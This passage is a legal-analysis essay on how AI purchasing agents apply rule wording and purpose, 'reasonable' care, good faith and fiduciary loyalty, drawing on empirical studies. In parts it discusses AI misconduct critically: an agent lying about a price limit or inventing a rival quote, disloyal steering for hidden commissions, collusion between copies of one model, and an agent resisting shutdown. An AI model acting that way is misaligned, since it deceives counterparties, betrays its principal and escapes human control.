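Violating the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old cases and 2.78 in the new ones. It raised the four models' ratings by about 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old cases and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. Violating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6 points in the old cases and 2.4 to 3.2 in the new ones. So the models responded to both wording and purpose, including in cases they could not have memorised. Nunes and colleagues had tried to match the two sets of cases exactly and had not expected wording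 to matter less in the new set. It did for both people and models, though the shift among people was small.

They then ran four newer and cheaper models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. This time they also varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale, in case the models tended to choose certain numbers. Wording still had a larger effect than purpose in every condition (1.75 to 2.72, against 0.80 to 1.19). The models' average ratings correlated closely with people's (median 0.91, minimum 0.78).

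The models' answers varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of answers to the same case averaged 1.16 points among people, 0.59 for Claude 3 and 0.57 for GPT-4o. It was about 0.7 for Gemini and Llama, which was not a statistically significant difference from people. Nunes and colleagues had already adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, to match human variation as closely as possible. Where people disagree about whether a guide dog breaks the rule, a thousand copies of one model may nearly all give the same answer. That makes the agents predictable, but any mistake in their shared reading would recur in almost every case.

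The experiments did not test the hardest part of purposive interpretation, deciding what a rule is for, because the purpose was given in the cases. Participants did not have to decide, for example, whether a rule was meant to protect a website or to prevent price comparisons. Nunes and colleagues also looked at a small sample of the models' written reasoning and found that it tended to be about the wording even where only the purpose had been violated. An auditor might therefore learn little from such reasoning about which purpose an agent had chosen.

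Judges' opinions are a harder test, because judges usually argue about what a statute is for. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 220 US Supreme Court opinions. The models classified each opinion on 14 questions, including whether it followed text or purpose. That question was among the five on which three law-trained annotators agreed with one another most often (76.4% to 81.2% of the time). On those five, the models agreed with the annotators almost as often (75.3% to 78.9%). This shows that models can recognise a textualist opinion about as well as trained people can, but the study did not test which method the models would choose themselves.

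Zheng and colleagues tested whether models can apply someone else's legal philosophy. They gave the models a case and a numerical profile of an unnamed judge's views on the 14 questions, and asked how that judge would decide. Each case had a majority and a dissent with opposite answers, so a model that ignored the profile would be right half the time. With the profile, the models averaged 61.7% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. For dissenting judges the average was only 40.6%, apparently because the models tended to recall what the Court had decided. A developer who instructs an agent to read like a textualist should therefore expect the instruction to have some effect, but should test whether the agent falls back on a familiar answer.

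### Why agreement with people doesn't settle the question

How much weight people give to a rule's wording and purpose changes with the circumstances, so an agent can't simply copy one fixed human weighting. Nunes and colleagues reuse data from an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues (2023), who made some participants answer within four seconds and others wait 15 seconds before answering. Violating the wording made people about 48 percentage points more likely to say that someone had broken the rule when they had to hurry, and 66 points more likely when they had to wait. The effect of violating the purpose was smaller for those who had to wait, at 24 points compared with 39 for those who had to hurry.

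The slower answers aren't necessarily better for being more considered. The suggested explanation for them is that the delay gives people time to suppress an immediate moral reaction. In the case of the guide dog, the reaction that it would be wrong to turn a blind man away may be the most sensible thought anyone has. Textualists and purposivists disagree about whether suppressing it is an improvement, so the experiment can't show which side is right.

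A delay had made people rely more on a rule's wording, but thinking for longer didn't have the same effect on models. Nunes and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five models available in July 2026 and found no detectable change in how most of them applied the rules. The effect of wording on Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. If people are the standard, this drop is a fault, but a purposivist could equally call it an improvement.

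The data pose some difficulty for textualists, who claim to follow what a competent reader would understand. If ordinary readers treat the guide dog as permitted, textualists have to explain why that understanding doesn't count as the sign's meaning. They could answer that participants were judging whether someone "broke the rule", which may mix the meaning of the words with sympathy for the person, or that the relevant readers of a statute are lawyers. Either way, a survey of restaurant customers can't show how strictly a particular legal system holds its officials to a law's wording.

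## What does "reasonable" mean when an AI agent has to apply it?

An agent that applies a restaurant's "No Dogs Permitted" sign literally will be right about nearly every animal that comes to the door. It can't apply a duty to take "reasonable" care that way, because the word doesn't separate careful acts from careless ones. Knowing the duty's purpose helps only a little, because the law of negligence, under which people must compensate those they carelessly injure, aims both to prevent injuries and to leave people free to go about their business. "Reasonable" care is a balance between these aims, and somebody has to decide where that balance lies.

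Courts did settle early that honestly doing your best is not enough to count as reasonable. In the English case of Vaughan v Menlove (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. After the fire, the court judged him against a man of ordinary prudence. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, thinks AI models and the people behind them should be held to a standard that is no more lenient. An agent therefore needs some account of what prudence requires, and legal theorists offer three main ones.

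### Custom, cost and justification

An agent can often find evidence of what people usually do, which is the simplest account of reasonable conduct, but people are usually careless about something. Rane points out that the average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, but a reasonable driver would not. A whole trade can be careless too. In 1932, a US appeal court blamed a tugboat's owners for sending it out without a working radio receiver. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that going without one was common practice, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

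Hand proposed a cost-benefit test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose the hotel's 40 new air conditioners hang on brackets above the guests' beds, and a technician would charge $400 to check the brackets. Without the check, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a unit falls and causes $60,000 of harm. The check reduces this chance to 1 in 1,000, which prevents an expected loss of $540, so the hotel should pay for it. A second check, which reduces the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, prevents an expected loss of only $30, so the hotel can reasonably skip it.

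The formula gives sensible answers only about particular precautions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that AI developers will argue that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. But the general usefulness of purchasing agents doesn't belong in the inequality unless the precaution would sacrifice it. If a confirmation step adds a few seconds to each order, B is the value of those seconds.

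On the third account, conduct is reasonable if people can justify it to those it affects. The tort theorist Gregory Keating defends such a view. Suppose the technician charges $800 for the first bracket check. The check still prevents an expected loss of only $540, so the hotel may skip it under Hand's formula. But the hotel keeps the $800 while the guest bears the risk of a broken skull, and the guest may fairly object to treating the savings and the risk as if they fell on the same person. A defender of the formula can reply that guests pay for precautions through their room rates and wouldn't want to fund every possible one. This reply is strongest when the people who bear the risk also share the savings, which the supplier of the air conditioners, for instance, might not.

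I think justifiability is the most convincing account of why carelessness wrongs people, but it is the hardest for an agent to apply because it provides no rule for weighing an injury against an expense. An agent can at least look up what is customary or calculate costs.

### Between the average and the ideal

Jurors often have to decide what is reasonable, so psychologists and lawyers have studied how ordinary people do it. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, surveyed more than 200 people about 13 quantities with some legal relevance, such as the number of weeks by which a building project overruns. As he predicted, the amount people called reasonable lay between the amount they thought average and the amount they thought ideal. For example, people who think builders finish six weeks late on average and should ideally finish on time might call a three-week delay reasonable.

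People therefore appear to judge what is reasonable by both what happens and what ought to happen. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the later evidence also supports this hybrid view and counts against the idea that people intuitively weigh costs and benefits. If so, an agent that copied average behaviour would usually be laxer than people expect, and one that aimed for the ideal would be stricter. An agent can't tell from this finding how far to move from the average towards the ideal. The jurors could also be wrong, because people could share a habit of excusing bad industry practice, as the tugboat owners hoped the court would.

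### Does cost matter at all?

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, compared how custom and cost affect judgments of negligence. Participants read four short accident stories in which someone had failed to take a precaution. The precaution was either common or uncommon and either cheap or expensive, and each participant saw all four combinations. They judged whether the person had been negligent and rated their confidence, and Jaeger combined the two answers into a score on a 21-point scale. Omitting a common precaution scored an average of 5 points higher for negligence than omitting an uncommon one. The precaution's cost made no statistically significant difference.

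Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment with 12 language models. He had each model play 117 invented people, matched to the US population on age, politics, income and other traits, and judge the four stories as each person, which produced 5,595 valid answers. The models also blamed people more for omitting a common precaution, though the effect was not significant in every model, and cost did not significantly affect their answers either. But they reacted less to custom than human participants did. Even the model closest to the human result raised its score by only 2.6 points. When Arbel asked the models directly, without the invented people, the closest one raised its score by 4.6 points. On his overall measure, however, role-playing brought the models slightly nearer to human answers.

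Arbel finds this striking because legal textbooks emphasise cost, so a model that merely repeated them should have given it more weight. The results suggest that models have learned something about how ordinary people assign blame. They don't show that models or people ignore cost, since an experiment can miss a small effect, and different stories might make cost more noticeable.

For an agent, agreeing with people on this point may even be a weakness, because custom is a poor guide to new practices and almost everything about purchasing by AI agents is new. If few agents test equipment before accepting it, a model that relies on custom may conclude that it needn't test either, which is the kind of reasoning Hand rejected in the tugboat case.

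Another of Arbel's experiments shows that it also matters whose sense of reasonableness a model has picked up. In the scenario, a seller assures a consumer orally and in writing that there is no extra charge, but the fine print allows one of $2.99. In the original study, lay people were more likely than people with legal training to think that the consumer had consented and that a court would enforce the term. On enforcement, most of the 12 models answered in the lay range and a minority in the range of the legally trained group. On consent, roughly four models resembled the lay group and five the legally trained group. In a third experiment, about lies that induce someone to buy, most of the nine models failed to reproduce the human pattern. Arbel used systems such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the results for particular models are dated.

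### Twenty-six models and 25 questions

In September 2026, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco published a larger comparison, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They used Tobia's 13 questions and added 12 of their own, on matters from police traffic stops to data breaches. They asked about half of their 500 participants for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount, so they could check whether models' answers leaned towards the ideal. They then asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question.

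Patel and colleagues compared the two sets of answers about reasonable amounts in three ways. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the overall distribution on 23. On 19 questions, one group tended to give higher numbers than the other. Only two questions, on construction delays and on how many inappropriate comments a co-worker can make before someone should report them, showed no significant difference of any kind. Many of the differences were moderate, but some were not:

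| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a competitor (non-compete) | 6 months | 12 months |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues say that the models generally track human judgments and that no median is wildly different from the human one. That understates a ninefold difference in how long a government may lock someone up. They also see a pattern of models favouring governments and companies, but they call it preliminary because they hadn't chosen the questions to test for it.

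Some of these gaps may come from laws and customs that the models had learned. The researchers asked everyone for a *legally* reasonable amount. US immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and landlord laws in many American states use 24 hours as the normal notice period, which is what most models answered. The models may have recalled rules that the participants didn't know. Patel and colleagues think such answers are unlikely to be in the training data, but that seems doubtful for these two questions. Employers write most non-competes, so a model that had learned the usual length from contracts would favour employers without any bias in its reasoning.

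Recalling a rule is an advantage if the rule applies to the case. An agent managing flats in a state with a 24-hour notice law should answer 24 hours, whatever a survey shows. But it may wrongly give the same answer where the law requires only "reasonable" notice and the tenant works nights. The models' answers were closer together than people's on most questions, with exceptions such as immigrant detention, where the typical distance from the median was 60 days among the models and 8 days among people. Agents that all treat a standard as the same fixed number could change the law in practice.

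Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and graduates than to those of women, non-white people, younger people and non-graduates. On a measure where 1 means an identical pattern, the models scored 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with non-graduates, and the gap between men and women was less than half as large. People's answers differed significantly between such groups on only three questions. An agent's operator has more reason to worry about a ninefold difference on one question than about these small average gaps.

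The study's results are also better evidence about a chatbot's first guess than about a considered judgment, because Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without any reasoning and supplied no facts beyond the question. A purchasing agent would have the contract, the test readings and time to look up cases. The newest models in the study date from 2025. The significance tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are, because 20 answers from one model are hardly independent.

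### Reasonable compared with whom?

Human judgments might be the wrong standard for an AI agent, even if it could match them perfectly, because software is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Legal scholars disagree about whether to compare an AI agent with a person, a well-designed AI system, or everyone who does the same job.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Human experts could then review what it did, and society already accepts that level of risk. Rane also recommends the reasonable person as a target for AI researchers, partly because people can anticipate and work around the kinds of mistakes a reasonable person might make. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records the best objection, which is that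 the human level may be too low for tasks at which AI can and should do better. For example, a reasonable hotel manager wouldn't read a 200-page technical manual before accepting a delivery, but an agent can do it in seconds.

Existing law partly answers this objection. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the American rule that courts take a person's superior skill or knowledge into account, so a surgeon who stops at a road accident must use what she knows. If "the same situation" includes the agent's abilities, the human standard rises with them. But a rising standard creates a problem that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) identifies in the similar rule for human agents. An agent built specifically to buy equipment would face a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Well-resourced developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the market to companies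 whose agents are less reliable.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for judging a system by its design. A system would meet the standard if its interface and architecture enforced certain norms for collaborating with the user, for instance by checking the user's constraints, asking for confirmation and logging where the agent departed from its instructions. One motivating case is a personal agent that allegedly committed its user to a large sponsorship payment. An auditor can verify these design features, which is an advantage over arguing about what a prudent person would have done. However, an agent could have all of them and still make a foolish decision, such as asking the hotel owner to confirm a rejection and giving her the wrong deadline.

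An article in Lawfare argues that judging the AI system itself lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they cause, and that negligence law should instead examine the people who build and manage the system. O'Keefe and colleagues report a compromise that would examine both the system and these people, and would hold the developer to a stricter standard the less reasonably the AI behaved.

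In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI system is negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for all people and AI systems engaged in the same kind of conduct. Suppose human drivers cover 90 million miles with 4 accidents per million, and self-driving cars cover 10 million with 2 per million. The combined rate is 3.8, so a self-driving car that has 3 accidents per million miles is not negligent. If self-driving cars later cover 90 of the 100 million miles at the same rates, the combined rate falls to 2.2, and the same car would be negligent. The standard therefore becomes more demanding as AI improves, and it works even while there are few AI systems to compare.

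Simply counting accidents treats a scratched bumper like a death. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a version from Diamantis that avoids this by comparing the average amount of harm. A harder objection to answer is that a good overall record doesn't show whether the system acted reasonably in the case at hand. Someone injured by an obvious blunder would lose because the system rarely blunders, whereas courts don't excuse a surgeon's mistake just because she makes few of them. The standard also needs a record of similar acts, which insurers keep for car accidents but nobody keeps for late rejections of air conditioners.

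These proposals differ less than they seem to for an agent in the middle of a task, because most of them are about who should pay afterwards. An operator can monitor incident rates across thousands of orders and improve the design, but the agent is making a single decision, which has no incident rate. It has to ask what a careful person with its information and abilities would do, which is close to the human standard with the surgeon's adjustment.

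### How long can the hotel wait?

Suppose the hotel is in the United States, where nearly every state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under section 2-602, a buyer who wants to reject goods must do so within a reasonable time after delivery and notify the seller. Under section 1-205, whether a time is reasonable depends on the nature, purpose and circumstances of the action. On the fourth day, guests complain that three units rattle at night.

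To apply custom, the agent would look at how long commercial buyers normally take to reject such equipment and how these two businesses have handled earlier deliveries. If it finds that most hotels that reject such equipment do so within two weeks, it can treat two weeks as a rough, flexible limit.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hotel's own installer caused the rattle, in which case sending the units back would waste $600 in freight. Waiting a week to find out would save an expected $120, but the three units would lose $270 in resale value in that time, so the agent shouldn't wait that long. It would do better to pay a technician $50 to look at the mountings the next day, since a day's delay costs only about $39.

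The supplier could hardly object to a few days of testing, because the hotel has to run the units to hear whether they rattle. The supplier could object if the hotel cooled its rooms with them all summer and returned them in September. So on the third account, the hotel can justify the time it needs to inspect the goods but not free use of them.

The accounts agree about a rattle that guests hear on day four. They differ if the rattle occurs only at full power and the first hot night is on day 20. Judged by custom, the hotel is probably late. On the other two accounts, the answer depends on whether the hotel could easily have found the defect sooner. It could have done so by turning all the thermostats down for an hour on the day of delivery, and a careful agent would ask the staff to do this.

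It is less clear whether the hotel gets less time because it uses an agent. Reading the test results and drafting a notice might take a manager three days and the agent three minutes. The hotel owes the duty as buyer, and the Code's text leaves open whether fast software is one of the "circumstances". It seems fair to expect speed in the steps the agent performs, but complaints still come only after guests have spent a night in the rooms. Applying the agent's pace to all buyers would be a mistake. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that AI agents that produce law might set standards of care that people cannot meet, and courts could set such a standard for a small hotel whose manager reads the mail once a week.

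The closest question in Patel and colleagues' study was how many weeks a customer may take to return a product ordered online when the warranty gives no period. The models tended to allow less time than people did. This error is fairly safe for the hotel's agent because it leads the agent to give notice early. If the supplier used the same model to decide whether customers had complained in time, the error would deprive those customers of their right to reject.

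If the hotel misses the deadline, it has accepted the units. It may still claim damages if it gave notice within a reasonable time of when it should have discovered the defect, and it can sometimes undo the acceptance if the defect substantially impairs the units' value to it. A complaint about noise may not count as a rejection, so once the technician has ruled out the mountings, the agent should state plainly that the hotel rejects those three units. The Code lets the parties set the period themselves unless their choice is manifestly unreasonable, so the next time the agent negotiates a purchase like this one, it can avoid most of the problem by asking for 30 days in writing.

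## What do good faith and loyalty require of an agent that makes deals for someone?

The hotel needs another 40 air conditioners for its new wing, and this time its agent wants 30 days to reject faulty units as well as a good price. A human buyer doing this job would owe the hotel loyalty. He would be its fiduciary, legally required to act for its benefit and not for his own or a third party's. The supplier isn't entitled to loyalty, but once there is a contract, the hotel owes it good faith, which means honesty and fair dealing. The buyer can honour or breach that duty on the hotel's behalf.

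An agent that confuses the two duties might treat the supplier as another client to help, or treat loyalty to the hotel as permission to cheat the supplier.

### Good faith towards the supplier

Section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, imposes a duty of good faith and fair dealing on each party in performing and enforcing a contract. Section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code does the same for sales of goods. Section 1-201 of the Code defines good faith as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", so an honest buyer who falls short of those standards still lacks good faith.

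The Alabama case of Neumiller Farms v Cornett (1979) shows how the duty of good faith limits a contractual right. A broker had agreed to buy potatoes at $4.25 per hundredweight, provided they made satisfactory potato chips. The market price fell to about $2, and the broker started complaining that the potatoes didn't chip well. The court held that the broker could reject potatoes only if its dissatisfaction was genuine.

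Suppose the hotel may likewise return any unit whose noise "does not satisfy the buyer", and a week after delivery the agent finds the same model for $150 less. The agent may return units that are too loud, but it may not use noise as a pretext for getting the lower price. People seldom check prices after buying something, but software can do it every hour, so this situation will arise more often with an AI agent. A developer could make the agent record whether the noise is acceptable before it looks at current prices.

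Section 205 doesn't cover negotiation. Until the parties have a contract, American law relies mainly on other rules, such as those against fraud and duress. English law also recognises no general duty to negotiate in good faith, which the House of Lords in Walford v Miles (1992) thought incompatible with the adversarial position of negotiating parties. Sections 241 and 311 of the German Civil Code, by contrast, oblige people to consider each other's interests from the start of negotiations, and section 242 requires debtors to perform as good faith and customary practice demand. An agent therefore needs to know which country's law applies before it can work out what "good faith" requires.

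In Bhasin v Hrynew (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished good faith from loyalty. A company that sold education savings plans had misled one of its dealers, Harish Bhasin, about its intentions and then declined to renew his contract. The court held that parties must not lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract, but that this does not impose a duty of loyalty or a general duty of disclosure. In Callow v Zollinger (2020), the same court found a breach where condominium managers had decided to end a winter maintenance contract but let the contractor believe it would probably be renewed. A party can knowingly mislead through half-truths and sometimes even silence, so an agent can't satisfy this duty just by checking that each of its statements is true.

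### Loyalty towards the hotel

Under section 8.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt stresses that this duty saves principals from anticipating and prohibiting every form of betrayal. The duty also limits how agents may interpret instructions, because they may not exploit gaps or ambiguities for their own or a third party's benefit. If the hotel's owner asks for "quiet units at a fair price", her agent can't interpret "fair" in whichever way earns its provider the most.

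The Restatement's more specific rules assume a human agent. For purchasing software, they might translate as follows:

| Part of loyalty | What the software would have to do |
|---|---|
| No secret profit (§ 8.02) | Choose suppliers without regard to what they pay the provider or operator |
| No self-dealing or acting for the other side (§ 8.03) | Not steer the hotel to the operator's own shop or negotiate for the supplier as well |
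| No competing with the principal (§ 8.04) | Not divert a scarce batch of units to the operator's own business |
| Confidentiality (§ 8.05) | Keep the hotel's price limit out of messages to suppliers, other customers' sessions and training data |
| Informed consent to conflicts (§ 8.06) | Tell the owner who is paying whom, and how much, in time for her to object |

Any profit goes to the company that supplies or deploys the software, so a rule that covered only profits made by the software itself would miss almost every case. Kolt similarly notes that although there is only limited evidence that current agents pursue their own interests, they can still fail their users, for example by passing on confidential information for marketing or for training new models.

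Consent is the requirement that companies are most likely to treat as a formality. Under section 8.06, the agent must disclose the material facts and deal fairly with the principal. The principal must consent either to a specific transaction or to a type of transaction she could reasonably expect. A line in the terms of service that the operator "may receive compensation from partners" is unlikely to be enough for an 8% commission on a $36,000 order, because it names neither the payer nor the amount.

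An agent must also tell its principal any relevant facts the agent knows or should know. Kolt notes that determining what an AI system "knows" is an unsolved scientific problem. But the operator knows about its own commission agreements, so it can have the software display them to the owner. Kolt also suggests a presumption of disloyalty, which would require the agent to justify how its actions served the user. An agent could do this by logging the offers it turned down and the reason for each.

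### "Is $700 your limit?"

The owner is buying 40 units and has told her agent she would pay up to $900 for each. The agent offers $700, and the supplier asks whether that is its limit. The difference between the two prices is worth $8,000 across the order.

If the agent answers "No, we can go up to $900", the supplier has no complaint, but the agent has betrayed a confidence, which may cost the hotel the whole $8,000. The answer would be loyal only if the owner had authorised it, perhaps because she needed the units by Friday and wanted to end the haggling. Revealing the limit without her permission is a natural mistake for a model trained as a helpful assistant. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) calls this the "multi-party loyalty problem". Most training and testing assumes that the user is the only person in the conversation, so the model learns to help whoever is talking to it, which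 is wrong when that person is the supplier. The problem can arise in small transactions too, since voice agents in the Qwen app and Honor's YOYO assistant already phone restaurants for their users.

The agent could instead say, "I don't discuss our budget." Neither duty normally forbids this in a commercial sale. But if the agent says "yes" whenever $700 really is the limit and refuses only when it isn't, the refusal reveals that the limit isn't $700. It has to refuse in both cases, even though this gives up a truthful "yes" that might have ended the haggling at $700. A human buyer can be less careful because people are inconsistent, but a supplier who deals with hundreds of copies of the same agent can learn what its refusals mean.

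A third reply is to deflect: "I'm offering $700, and another supplier has quoted $720." This is fine under both duties if the quote is real and the agent is free to reveal it. "The owner has told me to keep costs down" is riskier, even if true, because the supplier has just asked a yes-or-no question and may take this as a "yes". Contract law can treat a half-truth as a misrepresentation. It is better for the agent to change the subject openly than to imply an answer it wouldn't give directly.

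The remaining option is to lie and say, "Yes, $700 is the most we can pay." The lie could save the hotel money, and section 205 doesn't apply because the parties don't yet have a contract. Fraud law may not forbid it either. The American Bar Association's commentary on its rule against lying by lawyers says that, under the accepted conventions of negotiation, estimates of price and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact. So an agent designed to be loyal and to refuse only illegal acts might conclude that it should lie.

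There are several reasons to design the agent not to lie about its limit, even where the law tolerates it. Kolt quotes an English treatise on agency according to which an agent should be honest with third parties as well as with the principal. The law also tolerates only a narrow range of lies. An agent that learns to lie about its limit may also invent a rival quote, which is a lie about a fact and could let the supplier cancel the contract or sue. Copies of one agent also share a reputation. A supplier who catches one of them bluffing has reason to doubt the rest, including the hotel's agent when it truthfully mentions a quote of $720. An agent that never lies can't bluff, but suppliers have more reason to believe it. Since some principals would prefer an agent that bluffs, the operator should tell them beforehand that this one won't.

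A signed contract changes the answer. Suppose it gives the hotel an option on 20 more units, and the supplier asks whether to reserve the stock. If the owner has already decided against buying them, answering "probably" is a breach of good faith under the Canadian cases, and it would be hard to call that answer "honesty in fact" in the United States. The agent can still decline to answer. But if the supplier is reserving stock because of something the agent said earlier, the agent may have to correct that impression.

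### When the provider earns a commission

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a user who tells an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another vendor sells the same model for $300. In one version, the agent preferred the more expensive vendor because that vendor was committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent had acquired in training. In the other, the agent's provider had a deal with the vendor, perhaps including a commission.

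The agent obeyed the instruction in both versions, and the user may never find out about the extra $50. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl conclude that loyalty requires more than helpfulness, and they propose adding it to that list, along with disclosure of whether an AI agent is acting on a user's behalf.

The two versions call for different remedies. A user might well share the concern for animals, so the agent could show her both offers and let her choose. A commission is a worse problem, because the provider has a reason to hide the comparison. Desai and Riedl cite a report that the AI shopping service Daydream already takes a 20% commission on the sales it generates. Disclosing the commission would at least let users give the service's advice less weight. If a hotel trusts an agent to buy without further approval, it would be safer for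 the provider to pass all commissions on to the hotel and charge a flat fee.

### When one model serves both sides

Kolt notes that a buyer and seller might both use agents from the same company. A human agent can't act for both sides of a deal unless both principals give informed consent. It is unclear whether two copies of a model count as one agent. If they have separate instructions and memories, they look more like two employees of one firm than like one person with two clients. Desai and Riedl suggest that companies may have to put barriers between services, which here would mean preventing the supplier's copy from reading anything the hotel had told its own copy.

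A wall protects the $900 figure, but the figure still affects how the hotel's agent behaves. Without breaching any confidence, a supplier with access to the same model could simulate thousands of negotiations at different limits and see which limit best matches the replies it is getting. If the agent always gives the same answer about limits, the inference is harder, but the timing and size of its offers could still reveal something.

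The provider's interest may also affect both copies. If it earns a fee on every completed sale, it gains from agents that settle quickly, even when one of the parties ought to walk away. Both principals would want to know about that fee and the shared model. Kolt adds that agents might collude at the expense of outsiders. The two principals' consent wouldn't protect those outsiders, such as hotel guests who ended up paying higher room rates.

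### When the operator wants something else

An operator gives the model standing instructions in a system prompt, which the user usually can't see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company could put secret instructions there that conflict with the user's. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave ranked a developer's instructions above a user's. In one of its examples, a customer asked the Acme store's assistant for a competitor's product, and the approved answer was to say no and offer to describe Acme's similar products.

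We would not call a human shop assistant disloyal for giving this answer. Desai and Riedl note that if such a system were an agent, the law would treat it as the store's agent, not the customer's. It would be wrong, though, to let customers believe the system was acting for them. The operator in our hotel example sells its product as a purchasing agent for hotels, so the hotel is entitled to expect the agent to be on the hotel's side.

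An operator's instruction can still frustrate the owner without being disloyal. The operator may tell the agent to refuse unlawful orders or to ask for confirmation above $10,000. An instruction to prefer suppliers that use the operator's payment system is different, because it benefits the operator, possibly at the hotel's expense. One useful check is to ask whether the operator would willingly show the instruction to the hotel's owner before she signed up. If the instruction works only as long as she doesn't know about it, she can't have consented to it.

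### Who would owe the duty?

Software is not a legal person, so the hotel's purchasing system can't currently be a fiduciary, even if it behaves like one. A legislature or court could impose a duty of loyalty to the hotel on the model's provider, the operator or, with a larger change to the law, the system itself.

O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet all the traditional conditions for imposing fiduciary duties. The participants saw a strong initial case for treating either the developers and providers or the systems themselves as fiduciaries, though some worried that putting duties on the systems would deflect attention from the companies behind them. Desai and Riedl share this worry and want those companies to be responsible for their products. They recall that after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed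 a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

For liability in general, Kolt would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. By this test, if an operator negotiated a secret commission and instructed the agent to favour the supplier paying it, the operator is mainly responsible, since the provider may never have known about it. If the model reveals its user's price limit to anyone who asks, the provider is usually better placed to fix that, but an operator who noticed the problem and kept using the model would share the blame.

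The obvious objection to imposing the duty on the AI system itself is that the system has no money to pay damages and nothing to fear from punishment. Kolt explains why giving it something to lose could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a motive to put its own finances ahead of the principal's, which is the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. And punishment deters bad motives, but agents often fail through incompetence.

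Supporters of law-following AI answer that a duty has uses besides deterrence. Developers can build the agent to refuse disloyal acts, and O'Keefe and colleagues say this design compensates for the weakness of later sanctions. Desai and Riedl don't want software to bear the duty, but they are similarly hopeful about design. They think "avoid conflicts of interest in commercial transactions" might be precise enough for a company to design an agent that meets it and to prove that it has.

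This is a good answer to the claim that the duty would be empty, but it doesn't show that the system itself must owe the duty. A developer can build a loyal agent whether the law places the duty on the software or on the company. Design can't compensate a hotel that has already overpaid by $8,000, and it doesn't protect a hotel whose agent's operator finds disloyalty more profitable. Solving either problem requires holding someone with assets liable. It therefore seems best to use loyalty as a specification for the software and make the companies pay when it fails to meet that specification.

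Some at the workshop would widen the fiduciary duty so that an AI system owed it to many stakeholders, possibly including the general public, and balanced their interests. For a purchasing agent, this would defeat much of the purpose of loyalty. An agent that had to weigh the supplier's profit against the hotel's would be mediating between them instead of representing the owner. Good faith and the rest of the law already protect the supplier without requiring the agent to take the supplier's side.

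### From court opinions to sponsored eBooks

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023), an early attempt to use loyalty as a specification, imagines an AI financial adviser. The adviser gambles if it is told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement, and if it is told instead to maximise the probability of a comfortable minimum, it buys assets with a high stated value that she can't sell for anything like that amount. Nay proposed adding "and serve as a fiduciary to me" to the instruction, hoping that a model that had learned from past cases would avoid mistakes nobody had thought to list.

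He then tested whether the models of the time could recognise fiduciary conduct. From more than 18,000 US court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, he selected the 1,000 that discussed the subject most. He used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to break them down into situations, actions and the court's verdict on each action. After further filtering, just over 500 opinions remained. Each model was given a situation and an action and had to predict whether the verdict was positive or negative. Text-davinci-003 got 78% right, its predecessor 73%, and a small model from 2020 only 27%. Always giving the same verdict would have scored about 50%.

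The figures need some caution even as a record of how past models performed. Text-davinci-003 generated the answers it was graded against, which may have raised its score. The 27% also looks worse than it is, because models could answer "unsure", which was always wrong, so random guessing among the three answers would have scored about 33%. Some of the labelled examples record plaintiffs' allegations, which may differ from what a court finally decided. More importantly, recognising disloyalty in a description of someone else's conduct is easier than resisting an instruction to be disloyal.

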